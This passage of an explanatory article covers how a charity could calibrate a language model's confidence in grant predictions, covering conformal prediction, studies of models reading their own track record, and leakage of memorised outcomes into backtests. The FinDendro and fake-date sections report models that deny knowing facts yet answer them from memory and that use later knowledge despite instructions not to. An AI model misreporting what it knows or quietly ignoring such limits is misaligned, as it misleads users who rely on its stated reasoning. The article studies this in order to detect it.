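Neither result affects the fixed split, because conformal prediction doesn't require the model to be Bayesian. Even full conformal prediction needs only a predictor that ignores the order of its examples. That is weaker than requiring exchangeable predictions, because, as *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out, a model can ignore the order of its context and still violate the martingale property.

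### Average coverage and coverage for one kind of case

The 90% guarantee is also an average over new cases, so coverage can be much higher for some types of case than for others. Suppose 80% of the charity's applications are for small grants and 20% are for large ones. The intervals might cover 98% of the small ones and only 58% of the large ones, which still averages 90%. If the charity then applied for a large grant, the interval would be much less reliable than the charity expected.

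*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) reports this problem in an existing method that removes doubtful claims from a language model's answers. The method guarantees that, on average, 90% of the filtered answers contain no false claims. Its filtered short biographies were substantially less reliable for people who were probably rare in the model's training data.

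No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible description without strong assumptions about the data or uselessly large prediction sets. Few or no past cases have exactly the same description as the new one, so the error for that description can't be measured reliably.

The simplest way to get a guarantee for each of a few broad groups is to calculate a separate interval for each group from its own withheld cases. But a bounded 90% interval requires at least nine withheld cases in the group. If only six of the charity's 20 withheld cases are large grants, the interval for large grants is unbounded.

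### A prediction set is not a probability of being right

Conformal prediction also works when the outcome is "paid" or "refused". The score for each case can be 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. In the graded example near the start, the scores are 0.1 for the ten right answers at 90% confidence, 0.4 for the five right answers at 60%, and 0.6 for the five wrong ones. The 19th smallest score is 0.6, so the prediction set for a new application includes every outcome the model assigns a probability of at least 40%.

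If the model is 90% confident that the funder will refuse, the set contains only "refused". If it is 60% confident, the set contains both outcomes, so it is certain to be correct but useless to the charity.

The 90% is an average over all new applications, so a set containing only "refused" does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of refusal. Suppose half of the applications get a set with both outcomes. Those sets are always correct, so the sets with one outcome could be correct only 80% of the time and the average would still be 90%.

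Cherian and colleagues developed a method that instead reports a probability for each answer. This guaranteed level varies between answers so that most of each one can remain. In one example, GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering the answer at a fixed 90% level removed almost everything, while a 63% level kept nearly all of it. Over 100 random splits of a set of medical questions, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the filtered answers were free of errors. But each split used 2,354 labelled answers for calibration, far more than the charity has.

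With 20 withheld cases, exchangeability still gives two possible values for the probability that the new prediction is right. There are 21 predictions including the new one, and if $K$ of them are right, the new one has a $K/21$ chance of being right. The charity knows that 15 of the withheld predictions are right, so $K$ is 15 if the new one is wrong and 16 if it is right. The probability is therefore either 71% or 76%.

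This is the simplest example of a Venn predictor. One of the two numbers is exactly calibrated, but the charity can't know which until the funder decides. The pair needs no prior, unlike the posterior mean of 73%, which lies between the two numbers. But like the 75% score, the pair is the same for every new application.

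## Can the model read its own record and state a calibrated confidence?

The charity calculated its 75% outside the model, by dividing 15 right predictions by 20. It could put the record in the prompt instead. For each withheld case, the prompt would give the application, the model's prediction, its stated confidence and the funder's decision. The charity would then ask how confident the model is in its prediction for the new application, as a percentage, and let the model account for its five mistakes.

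The best argument for asking the model to state a confidence from its own record is that it can judge which past cases matter. Suppose 12 of the withheld applications were for small grants, and the model got 11 of them right. The other eight were for large grants, and it got four right. If the new application is for a large grant, 50% is a better confidence than the overall 75%, and a model that reads the record might notice this. The best argument against is that the model can ignore the record, whereas dividing the number of correct answers by the total always uses it. In most experiments so far, models have adjusted their confidence in the right direction but not by enough.

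### Nine coding contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models on nine contracts, offered in sequence, to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt, and the instructions included a warning that failing on an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence.

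The team built the series from 271 tasks that every tested model could solve and 193 that none could. They listed all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks and filled each with randomly chosen tasks. Half of the tasks at every position were solvable, so a calibrated model's predictions would average 50%. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the team replaced the tasks whose solvable or unsolvable label was wrong for those models.

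Even on the ninth contract, every model's average prediction was above 50%. GPT-4.1's average prediction hardly changed over the series, and its profit stayed near zero, which is what accepting every contract would earn. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did much better, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract and increasing its profits. But its stated confidence fell only somewhat, and its discrimination didn't improve. Discrimination typically improved a little in the other models, but it got worse in several smaller ones.

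A small drop in confidence can change a lot of decisions if the model is cautious about losses. If a model treats losing $1 as twice as bad as gaining $1 is good, it breaks even when $p = 2(1-p)$, or at about a 67% chance of success. If its confidence on a typical contract falls from 70% to 65%, it switches from accepting to declining. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models were risk-averse and that their decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. So Claude Sonnet 3.5 could make better decisions while its probabilities were still too high, but that is little help to the charity, which wants the probability itself.

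One limitation of the experiment is that the models saw results only for the contracts they accepted. A model with some ability to tell which contracts it can solve will succeed more often on these than on the ones it declines. For example, it might accept six of the first eight contracts and succeed on four, a 67% success rate, even though only half of all contracts are solvable. Some of the remaining overconfidence may therefore come from the skewed record rather than from a failure to read it. A withheld-case test avoids this problem because the charity scores every prediction.

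The second limitation is that the team switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task while estimating its chances. In a separate experiment on longer software tasks, they left reasoning on for some models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reasoning models' confidence was no better than the other models'. But the prompts in that experiment contained no results from earlier tasks, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps a model use a record.

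### A scored game in the prompt

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, gave models a more explicit record. Each model first played a 50-round game using four-option questions from TruthfulQA. In every round it chose an answer, stated a confidence $c$, and received a score:

$$s_{\text{right}}=30\log_2(4c),\qquad s_{\text{wrong}}=30\log_2\frac{4(1-c)}{3}$$

If the model states 90% confidence, it gains 55 points for a right answer and loses 87 for a wrong one. At 99%, it gains 60 or loses 187. The model maximizes its expected score by stating its true chance of being right, $q$. For a stated confidence $c$, the expected score is highest when $q/c=(1-q)/(1-c)$, which means $c=q$.

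The team then put a replay of the game in the prompt before each new question. The replay listed every answer, confidence and score, along with the model's running accuracy and average confidence. It also labelled the model "overconfident" if its confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than five points. The model could therefore apply its record without doing much arithmetic.

The new questions came from three other benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table shows the average ECE with and without the record, and with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

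| Model | Neither | Record only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.534 | 0.474 | 0.231 | 0.176 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.151 | 0.118 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Average | 0.311 | 0.279 | 0.166 | 0.130 |

Adding the record lowered the ECE in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.01 to 0.06. Most of the fall in average ECE came from reasoning, and much of that came from higher accuracy rather than better self-assessment. On GSM8K, for example, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 13% to 85%. Its ECE without reasoning was 0.833, which suggests that it was about 96% confident. If it had still stated 96% confidence with reasoning, its ECE would have fallen to about 0.11, slightly below the actual 0.133.

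The record also had a mixed effect on discrimination. It raised the average AUROC from 0.641 to 0.658 without reasoning, but lowered it from 0.692 to 0.677 with reasoning.

The published accuracies allow a rough comparison between the models' stated confidences and a constant confidence equal to each model's accuracy. With the record but no reasoning, the stated confidences had an average Brier score of 0.288, worse than the 0.195 the constant would have scored. With both the record and reasoning, the two were about level, at 0.166 for the stated confidences and 0.170 for the constant. A separate constant for each benchmark would have scored better than the single constant.

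This comparison favours the constant, because the constant uses the accuracy on the new questions themselves. The models' record came from TruthfulQA, so they had to generalise from it to different subjects. A charity that shows the model its record on the same funder would give it an easier task.

### A record of similar cases

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, tested newer models and used both approaches at once. Their method, XConf, stores the model's past tasks along with its stated confidence and whether it succeeded. After each result comes in, the model also writes a short lesson about what went wrong or right. When a new task arrives, XConf produces two estimates:

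- **Recall** finds the 50 stored tasks most similar to the new one in content and stated confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. If the model states 90% on a kind of task it has usually got right 60% of the time, Recall gives about 60%.
- **Reflect** shows the model those past tasks, their results and the lessons. It asks the model to name any recurring mistake and then to state a new confidence.

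XConf averages the two to get its final confidence. It was tested on nine benchmarks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5 397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main comparison was with self-consistency, which samples ten answers to the same question and uses their agreement as the confidence. XConf's AUROC was as good or better in 23 of 24 comparisons, its ECE was much lower, and it generated only one answer per task. On agent tasks, such as operating apps, skipping the 10% of tasks with the lowest confidence raised the success rate on the rest by up to 8.7 points.

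This is the strongest result so far for using a record, but it is not clear evidence that a model can read its record and state a calibrated confidence without help. Recall is calculated outside the model, and the headline figures are for the average of Recall and Reflect.

Averaging also has a drawback. If the charity's arithmetic gives 75% and the model says 95%, the average is 85%, which leaves half of the overconfidence in place. For two estimates $a$ and $b$ and an outcome $y$, the squared error of the average is

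$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-y\right)^2=\frac{(a-y)^2+(b-y)^2}{2}-\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

The average therefore never scores worse than the midpoint of the two scores, but it can score worse than the better of the two. It is worth using only if the model's number includes useful information that the arithmetic misses.

XConf also needs more data than the charity has. The benchmarks supplied between about 500 and 12,000 graded tasks per model, and Zhang and colleagues used those tasks to fit their similarity measure too. The charity has only 20 past cases, so recall can't find 50 neighbours. It would have to use all 20, which would give the charity's original 75%.

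### Does a model have inside knowledge of its own reliability?

We would have more reason to ask the model about its own record if it had privileged access, meaning information about its reliability that an outsider lacks. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models predict whether their own and other models' answers were right.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B on this task, using questions from MMLU. The predictor saw only the question in one version and both the question and the answer in the other. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

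| What the predictor judged | Qwen as predictor | Llama as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, question only | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama, question only | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen, question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama, question and answer | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted both models' performance better than Llama did, whereas each model should have predicted its own performance best if it had inside knowledge. The gap was largest when the predictor could see Llama's answer, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly and so detect Llama's mistakes.

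The pattern was similar without fine-tuning. The team had five smaller models judge their own and one another's answers, and Qwen3 8B was the best predictor for all five. It judged Mistral 7B's answers with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 when Mistral judged its own. These experiments don't rule out that larger models have inside knowledge of their own answers, or that models have it on other tasks. But they suggest that if the charity wants a second opinion on a prediction, it should ask its most capable model, even if a different model made the prediction.

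Past results helped, but this depended on how the team supplied them. In the version that changed no weights, the team found the five of a model's graded answers most similar to the new one and put them in the predictor's prompt. The predictor then stated a percentage.

| Predictor | Model it judged | ECE, without → with examples | AUROC, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.166 → 0.119 | 0.725 → 0.796 |
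| Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.161 → 0.103 | 0.833 → 0.862 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.160 → 0.155 | 0.738 → 0.726 |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.160 → 0.166 | 0.805 → 0.785 |

The larger predictor improved on both measures, which is direct evidence that a model can learn something from a few relevant past cases. The smaller predictor did not improve. The larger one was still off by more than ten points on average, even with about 10,000 graded answers to draw its five examples from.

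The trained version did much better. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on graded answers from eight models, including Gemma and Llama. The fine-tuned model had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.865 on Gemma's answers, and an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.890 on Llama's. Because they post-trained the model that judges the answers, their method is closer to CalibFormer, the small network trained on other tasks, than to a pretrained model reading its prompt.

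Training on one task also didn't fully carry over to another. When the team moved the trained predictor from MMLU to TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.105. Fitting a standard calibration curve to 5% of the TriviaQA answers (about 700) lowered the ECE to 0.031, so the predictor still needed a correction computed outside the model.

### What training teaches a model about itself

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would assign to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with this probability (0.04). After training, the correlation on new topics was 0.73.

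The trained confidence reflected different things on different questions. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, it tracked accuracy. On medical and academic questions about topics absent from training, it tracked output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option:

$$1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal.

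A model can be consistent but wrong. If it gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its output consistency is 0.88, but its probability for the correct answer is only 0.01. The trained models were strongly overconfident on questions like this from unfamiliar topics. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

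Yax and colleagues describe consistency as first-person knowledge because it is a property of the model's own state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, which an outside observer could get by watching the model answer similar questions. A withheld-case test gives the charity this third-person knowledge without any training, but the knowledge still applies only to similar cases.

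The distinction also helps explain why a confident model can fail on a private task. If the charity's model assigns ambitious projects a high probability of funding, but this funder doesn't like them, it will be consistently wrong. The charity could detect the mistake from the outcomes but not from the model's probabilities. The evidence comes from small, compressed models answering without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

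Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a Qwen2.5 7B agent to state, at each step of a task, the chance that it would eventually succeed. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, the AUROC of its estimates rose from 0.46–0.58 before training to 0.68–0.85 afterwards. In a further experiment with a live agent, the agent mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail, and found it harder to tell successful from failing attempts at the same task.

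### Asking about effort instead

The charity could also ask the model for something other than a probability. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the task had required, and their ability to do it. Effort and ability ratings often separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence ratings did.

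Using the best scale for each model raised the AUROC by about 7 to 10 points on average compared with using confidence. Part of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers compared all seven scales on the same answers and reported the best, whereas a user would have to choose the scale in advance.

The charity would need its withheld cases to convert an effort rating of 3 into a probability. Suppose the model rated ten of its predictions on those cases as low effort and got nine right, and rated the other ten as high effort and got six right. Each new prediction would then get its group's accuracy as its confidence, which is 90% for low effort and 60% for high effort.

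### Which approach does the evidence favour?

The evidence favours calculating the confidence outside the model. Models given their past results usually became less overconfident, but their stated confidence was often still far from their actual accuracy. An external calculation gets the average confidence right as long as the past cases are a fair sample.

Some models state calibrated confidences without seeing a record of their own accuracy. In the age-at-death test by Michael and colleagues, the five reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5%, and their true chance of being right was 54.2%. But a model may have learned the probabilities for that task from public life tables in training, and no such tables exist for one funder's decisions.

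The model's best advantage is its ability to judge which past cases are relevant, though arithmetic can partly match it. The charity can calculate separate rates for large and small grants, and Recall does something similar automatically. But small groups give imprecise rates. Four right out of eight large grants, for example, has a 95% Wilson interval of 0.22 to 0.78. A model might do better by using general knowledge about which features matter to funders, or it might rely on a similarity unrelated to the outcome.

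The charity can check this on its own cases. For each of the 20 withheld applications, it would show the model the results for the other 19 and ask how confident the model is in the prediction it already made. This takes 20 more calls. The charity can then compare the Brier score of these confidences with the flat rule's score, calculated in the same way.

For a prediction that was right, the other 19 include 14 right ones, so the flat rule gives 14/19, or 74%. For one that was wrong, it gives 15/19, or 79%. The flat rule's Brier score is then

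$$\frac{15\,(14/19-1)^2+5\,(15/19-0)^2}{20}=0.208$$

This is higher than the 0.1875 calculated earlier because the flat rule no longer uses the outcome of the case it is predicting. If the model's stated confidences score far below 0.208, the charity has some reason to use them. If the difference is small, it could easily be chance with only 20 cases, so the flat rate is the safer choice.

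## What happens when the model already knows the outcomes?

A withheld-case test works only if the model has to predict the withheld outcomes, but those outcomes may be in its training data. Many funders publish lists of the grants they make. If the training data included such a list, the model may have memorized which of the charity's old applications succeeded. It can't have memorized the outcome of the new application, because the funder hasn't decided yet, so the test score would overstate the model's accuracy on that application.

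Leakage occurs when the outcome of a withheld case reaches the model before it predicts. The outcome can be in the model's weights, in web search results, or in the wording of the case itself.

### How much recall adds to the score

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time when it really has to predict, but it remembers the outcomes of 40% of the withheld cases perfectly. Its measured accuracy is

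$$0.4\times 1+0.6\times 0.6=0.76$$

In general, if the model recalls a share $r$ of the cases and has a true skill of $s$ on the rest, the measured accuracy $m$ and the true skill are

$$m=r+(1-r)s,\qquad s=\frac{m-r}{1-r}$$

The charity sees only the score, $m$. A score of 76% could come from a skill of 76% and no recall, a skill of 60% and 40% recall, or a skill of 50% and 52% recall. Collecting more cases doesn't help. With 200 withheld cases, the 95% Wilson interval around 76% would be 70% to 81%, which excludes the true skill of 60%.

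Recall also breaks the conformal guarantee, because the new case is no longer exchangeable with the withheld ones. The interval for the funder's waiting time used the 19th smallest of 20 errors and had 90.5% coverage. If the model recalls eight of the 20 waiting times exactly, those eight errors are zero, and the 19th smallest error is the 11th smallest of the other 12. Coverage for the new case then falls to 11/13, or 85%. If the model recalls 16 of them, coverage falls to 3/5, or 60%.

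### Can the model tell which outcomes it knows?

Testing a forecasting method on past events is called backtesting. People who backtest language models usually try to prevent recall in one of three ways: they use only events after the developer's stated training cutoff, ask the model what it knows, or tell it to answer as if the date were earlier. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all three in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*.

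Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. They include monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. For each fact, the model answered four separate multiple-choice questions:

- **Value:** What was the figure for this month?
- **Recall:** The same question, but every possible answer appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess.
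- **Predict:** The model predicts the figure, again choosing between a claim to know the outcome already and a real prediction.
- **Dated prediction:** The same as Predict, except that the prompt tells the model to assume it is the last day of the previous month.

Economic figures often barely change from month to month, so a model could get many of these right without having memorized them. The team therefore measured accuracy only on numerical facts where repeating the previous month's figure would give the wrong answer. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so for its decisions they computed accuracy separately for rises, cuts and months with no change, then averaged the three. With these controls, guessing scores about 27%.

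The team then estimated when each model's knowledge ends, defined as the last quarter in which its accuracy on the value question stays above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 accuracy and chance. The team also told four models from 2024 and 2025 to assume an earlier date, and the table shows the results.

| Model | Claims to know the outcome, no date → dated | Accuracy, no date → dated | Dated accuracy before the boundary | Dated accuracy after it |
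|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% | 83% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% | 45% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% | 48% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% | 51% | 29% |

The instruction changed how the models labelled their answers but hardly changed their accuracy. GPT-5 labelled 99% of its dated answers before the boundary as predictions, and 82% of those were right. After the boundary, only 39% of all its answers were right. If 39% is its real skill at this task, the formula above gives $r=(0.83-0.39)/(1-0.39)=0.72$, so it was recalling about 72% of the earlier outcomes. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the later facts were no harder to predict.

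Asking the model what it knows didn't work much better. GPT-5 said it didn't know 46% of the facts from before its boundary, but it answered 75% of those correctly. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave the correct price, $55.51, as a guess. When told that it was still December 2020, it again said it didn't know the price and gave $55.51 as a prediction. Discarding every case the model claims to know would therefore still leave many remembered outcomes in a backtest.

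The models' claims about what they knew were somewhat informative. GPT-4o was right on 83% of the facts it claimed to know and 34% of those it claimed not to know, so throwing out the first group would remove most of the facts it could recall. But a user can't tell in advance whether a model is right when it denies knowing a fact.

Stated cutoffs were the safest of the three. GPT-5's measured boundary matched its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama's measured boundary was mid-2021, but its stated cutoff was December 2023, so a user who trusted the stated date would have discarded two and a half years of usable cases. A model can still have learned some facts from after its measured boundary. All four models did slightly better than chance on data from after their boundaries, perhaps by extrapolating trends. Qian and colleagues tested only US financial data, and the boundary may differ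 for other subjects.

### Fake dates

The FinDendro questions have right answers that the model could recall. Recall is harder to detect in a forecast with a reasoned explanation, because the model may use what it remembers without mentioning it. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks for this kind of recall by changing only the date.

One prompt tells the model that it is May 2005 and that the US interest rate is 3.0%, growth is 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%. It instructs the model not to use any other knowledge from after May 2002, and asks for the interest rate a year ahead. A second prompt gives the same figures and instruction but says that it is February 2030. A model that follows the instruction has no basis for treating the two dates differently, because both fall after May 2002. If its forecasts differ, it is probably using information about 2005 and later.

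The pair ran this test on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, three variables (interest rates, inflation and growth), and 100 forecasts for each real date and each fake one. All three models failed on all three variables. They also failed a second version, in which the order applied only to knowledge from after the real forecast date. A model can fail without showing a difference on every date, and the gaps were largest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

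The forecasts for November 2008 show how hard it is to tell from a single answer whether a model is using its knowledge of later events. Growth was 0.8%, inflation was 3.7% and the interest rate was 1%. With the real date, the models usually concluded that a recession was starting and made low forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified this without mentioning any actual event, and its reasoning looked sound. With the fake date, it took the same figures as a warning about inflation. Qwen3's use of later events was easier to see when it forecast inflation from August 2008, because it cited the sharp fall in oil prices in "late 2008 and early 2009".

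A model can fail this test without any leakage if its forecasts depend on the date itself, for example because it predicts different growth in different seasons. Qwen3's forecasts did depend on the date to some extent. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by comparing forecasts across future dates, whose outcomes no model could have seen in training. Those forecasts usually differed much less than the forecasts for real and fake dates did. A model could also pass the test despite leakage, if the leak affects both forecasts equally. The test also doesn't measure how much the leak raises accuracy.

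The charity could try a version of this by changing the year on its withheld applications. If the predictions change, it should be suspicious of the score.

### Leakage through search

A model that can search the web may find the outcome even if it doesn't remember it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that restricting the search to pages from before the outcome doesn't reliably prevent this. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Website owners often update a page without changing its date, and sidebars and comments can contain later news.

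The ranking of search results can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect that the search engine ranks old pages using later information about which ones matter, but they can't see how it ranks them. Filtering out pages that mention later events wouldn't fix the ranking.

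Several safeguards used together can reduce the problem. Murphy used four when he tested his forecasting system, but an audit still found later information in 1.5% of the search results that remained.

### Leakage through the cases themselves

The choice of cases can also reveal their outcomes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" A backtest run in 2025 could include this question only if the answer was already known, and since she would have turned 100 in 2026, that answer had to be "no". A model can infer this from the date of the test, without any information about her health. In one published set of questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial to predict given the date by which they had resolved.

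The charity could make the same mistake with recent applications. If its funder refuses weak applications within a month but takes six months to approve good ones, every application from the last few months with a known outcome was refused. A model could learn from the shown cases that recent dates mean "refused" and score well on the withheld ones, but it would then predict "refused" for the new application because its date is the most recent. To avoid this, the charity should use only applications old enough that either decision would have arrived by now.

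Questions written after the event are worse because their details can give away the answer. Some researchers have a language model turn news articles into questions that someone could have asked beforehand. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened.

To measure the effect, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on questions from one of these datasets and gave it no news. It got up to 80% of the later four-option questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions that people had written in advance on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the same approach got 55% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

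A charity that summarises its old applications from memory could introduce similar clues. Staff who know an application succeeded may describe it as "a strong partnership with the council", and they may dwell on the weaknesses of one that failed. The charity should paste in the text it originally submitted.

The evaluation should also include a check for applications that reveal the outcomes of others. If a shown application from 2025 mentions "our 2023 grant", the model can infer that the funder paid in 2023. Related applications should therefore be either all shown or all withheld.

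### Using only cases after the training cutoff

The surest way to prevent recall is to withhold only cases whose outcomes the model can't have seen. The model's release date is a safer limit than its stated training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date. That answer may have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a meeting, but the researchers recommend leaving a gap of at least a few months. Even the release date can fail for a chat service, because the developer can add recent news to the hidden instructions that come before the user's prompt.

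The drawback is that there are few such cases. If the charity's model came out six months ago and the funder decides one application a month, the charity has six. If the model gets five of them right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy is 0.44 to 0.97. A newer model may have trained on those six outcomes, so the charity would have to collect new cases to test it. Paleka and colleagues show that developers have been releasing models sooner after their training cutoffs and releasing new ones more often, which leaves less time to collect cases for each.

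The shown cases can be any age, since their outcomes are in the prompt anyway. With a fixed split, the charity can show its old applications and save all the recent ones for scoring. Leave-one-out doesn't allow this, because it scores the old applications too.

### Freezing the search results

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces live web search with a fixed archive of about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 Reddit forums, dated January 2024 to January 2026. Each question comes from the prediction market Polymarket and has its own cutoff, and the database returns only posts from before that cutoff.

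Nine small and medium-sized open-weight models answered 216 questions, with and without the archive. The archive lowered the Brier scores of eight of them. Qwen3 32B's score, for example, fell from 0.234 to 0.179. So search helps with forecasting even when it can't find the answer, at least on topics like sport that people discuss in factual detail beforehand. But the archive made predictions about entertainment worse. Most of those questions were about whether a song would reach number one, and the models wrongly treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that it would.

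A frozen archive controls what the model can look up, but not what it memorized in training. Ye and colleagues avoided recall by choosing models trained before the events, so their method still needs cases from after the training cutoff.

Their scores may also be too optimistic for new questions. They kept a question only if an automated check found strong evidence in the earlier posts. That check used the known outcome to judge how well the posts supported it, so nobody can select new questions this way. They also balanced the outcomes, although 83% of the original yes-or-no questions had resolved to "no". The comparison between models with and without the archive is informative, but a user shouldn't expect the same accuracy on a typical Polymarket question.

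### Models trained only on older text

A developer can prevent recall by training a model only on text from before a certain date. The charity could then use all of its applications from after that date. But these models are usually tiny, because each cutoff requires a separate training run. The ones Eliseev and Seleznev know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern language models.

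Qian and colleagues tested 11 model versions from three families, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, with cutoffs from 2014 to 2022. The models' accuracy was between 25% and 29% both before and after the cutoff, which is about what guessing would get. There was no sign that they had learned about events after the cutoff, but they had also learned little about earlier events. These results therefore can't show whether a large model with a strict cutoff would be a useful forecaster.

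Even a good model of this kind would solve the charity's problem only if the charity also used it for the new application. If the charity tests a small model from 2020 and then relies on a current one, it hasn't measured the accuracy of the model it is using.

### Private and newly made cases

The charity's own files are safer to test with than public questions because most of them have never been online. But funders usually publish the grants they make and not the applications they refuse, so a model might recognise the successful projects and answer "refused" for everything unfamiliar. It would do very well on the withheld cases and then answer "refused" for every new application, good or bad.

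The FinDendro results suggest a better check than asking the model whether it remembers. The charity could remove the descriptions and give the model only the names of the charity and funder and the date of each withheld application, with no shown cases. With so little to base a prediction on, a model that clearly beats the accuracy of always choosing the more common outcome is probably recalling some of the decisions. With 20 cases, the check would detect recall only if the model remembered many of them.

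For some tasks, the user can make new cases. For example, a program can produce thousands of arithmetic problems with known answers, most of which no model will have seen. This works only if a rule determines the answer. The charity can invent grant applications, but only the funder can say which ones it would have approved.

### Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff

If a model does much better on cases from before its cutoff than on later ones, recall is an obvious explanation. But the charity needs a lot of cases to detect such a gap. If the model is right on 16 of 20 cases from before the cutoff and 12 of 20 from after it, the gap is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 14, so it could easily be chance.

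A real gap can also have causes other than leakage. The later cases may be harder, or the funder may have changed its priorities. Murphy found that differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in his system's performance, so two sets of questions can give quite different scores without any leakage.

Eliseev and Seleznev describe another possibility, which they call context bias. A model's training data includes a great deal about the economy of 2019, such as policy announcements and expert commentary, and the model can use this to forecast 2020 even if it hasn't memorized what happened that year. For dates after its training ended, it has only the information in the prompt, so its accuracy will fall even if it never relied on memorized outcomes.

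An older model can help separate these explanations. Suppose a new model's accuracy falls from 80% on cases before its cutoff to 60% on cases after it. An older model, whose cutoff is before both sets of cases, falls from 62% to 57%. The later cases were probably about five points harder, so recall and lost context would account for around 15 points of the new model's drop. This estimate is approximate because the difference in difficulty may not be the same for both models.

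The later score is the better estimate for the charity to use in choosing a confidence, whether the earlier score was higher because of recall or because the model knew more of the context. The charity's new application will also come after the cutoff, when the model has neither advantage. The later score would be too low only if the later cases happened to be unusually hard.

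## When do past cases misrepresent the new one?

Suppose nothing has leaked, and the charity's model predicted 15 of its 20 withheld cases correctly. The 75% can still be wrong for the new application, because the guarantees described earlier require that application to be exchangeable with the past ones. Exchangeability commonly fails because the funder has changed, the new application is of a different kind, the charity's files contain only some of its past cases, or the charity acts on the prediction and changes the outcome.

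### The world changes

A model can find a real pattern in past cases and keep following it after its cause has gone. *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* (Dan Schwarz, May 2026) describes three examples from FutureSearch, which develops forecasting agents. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 and answered questions from BTF-2, a benchmark of 1,417 past events introduced in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). Agents research each question offline, in a frozen collection of 15 million documents.

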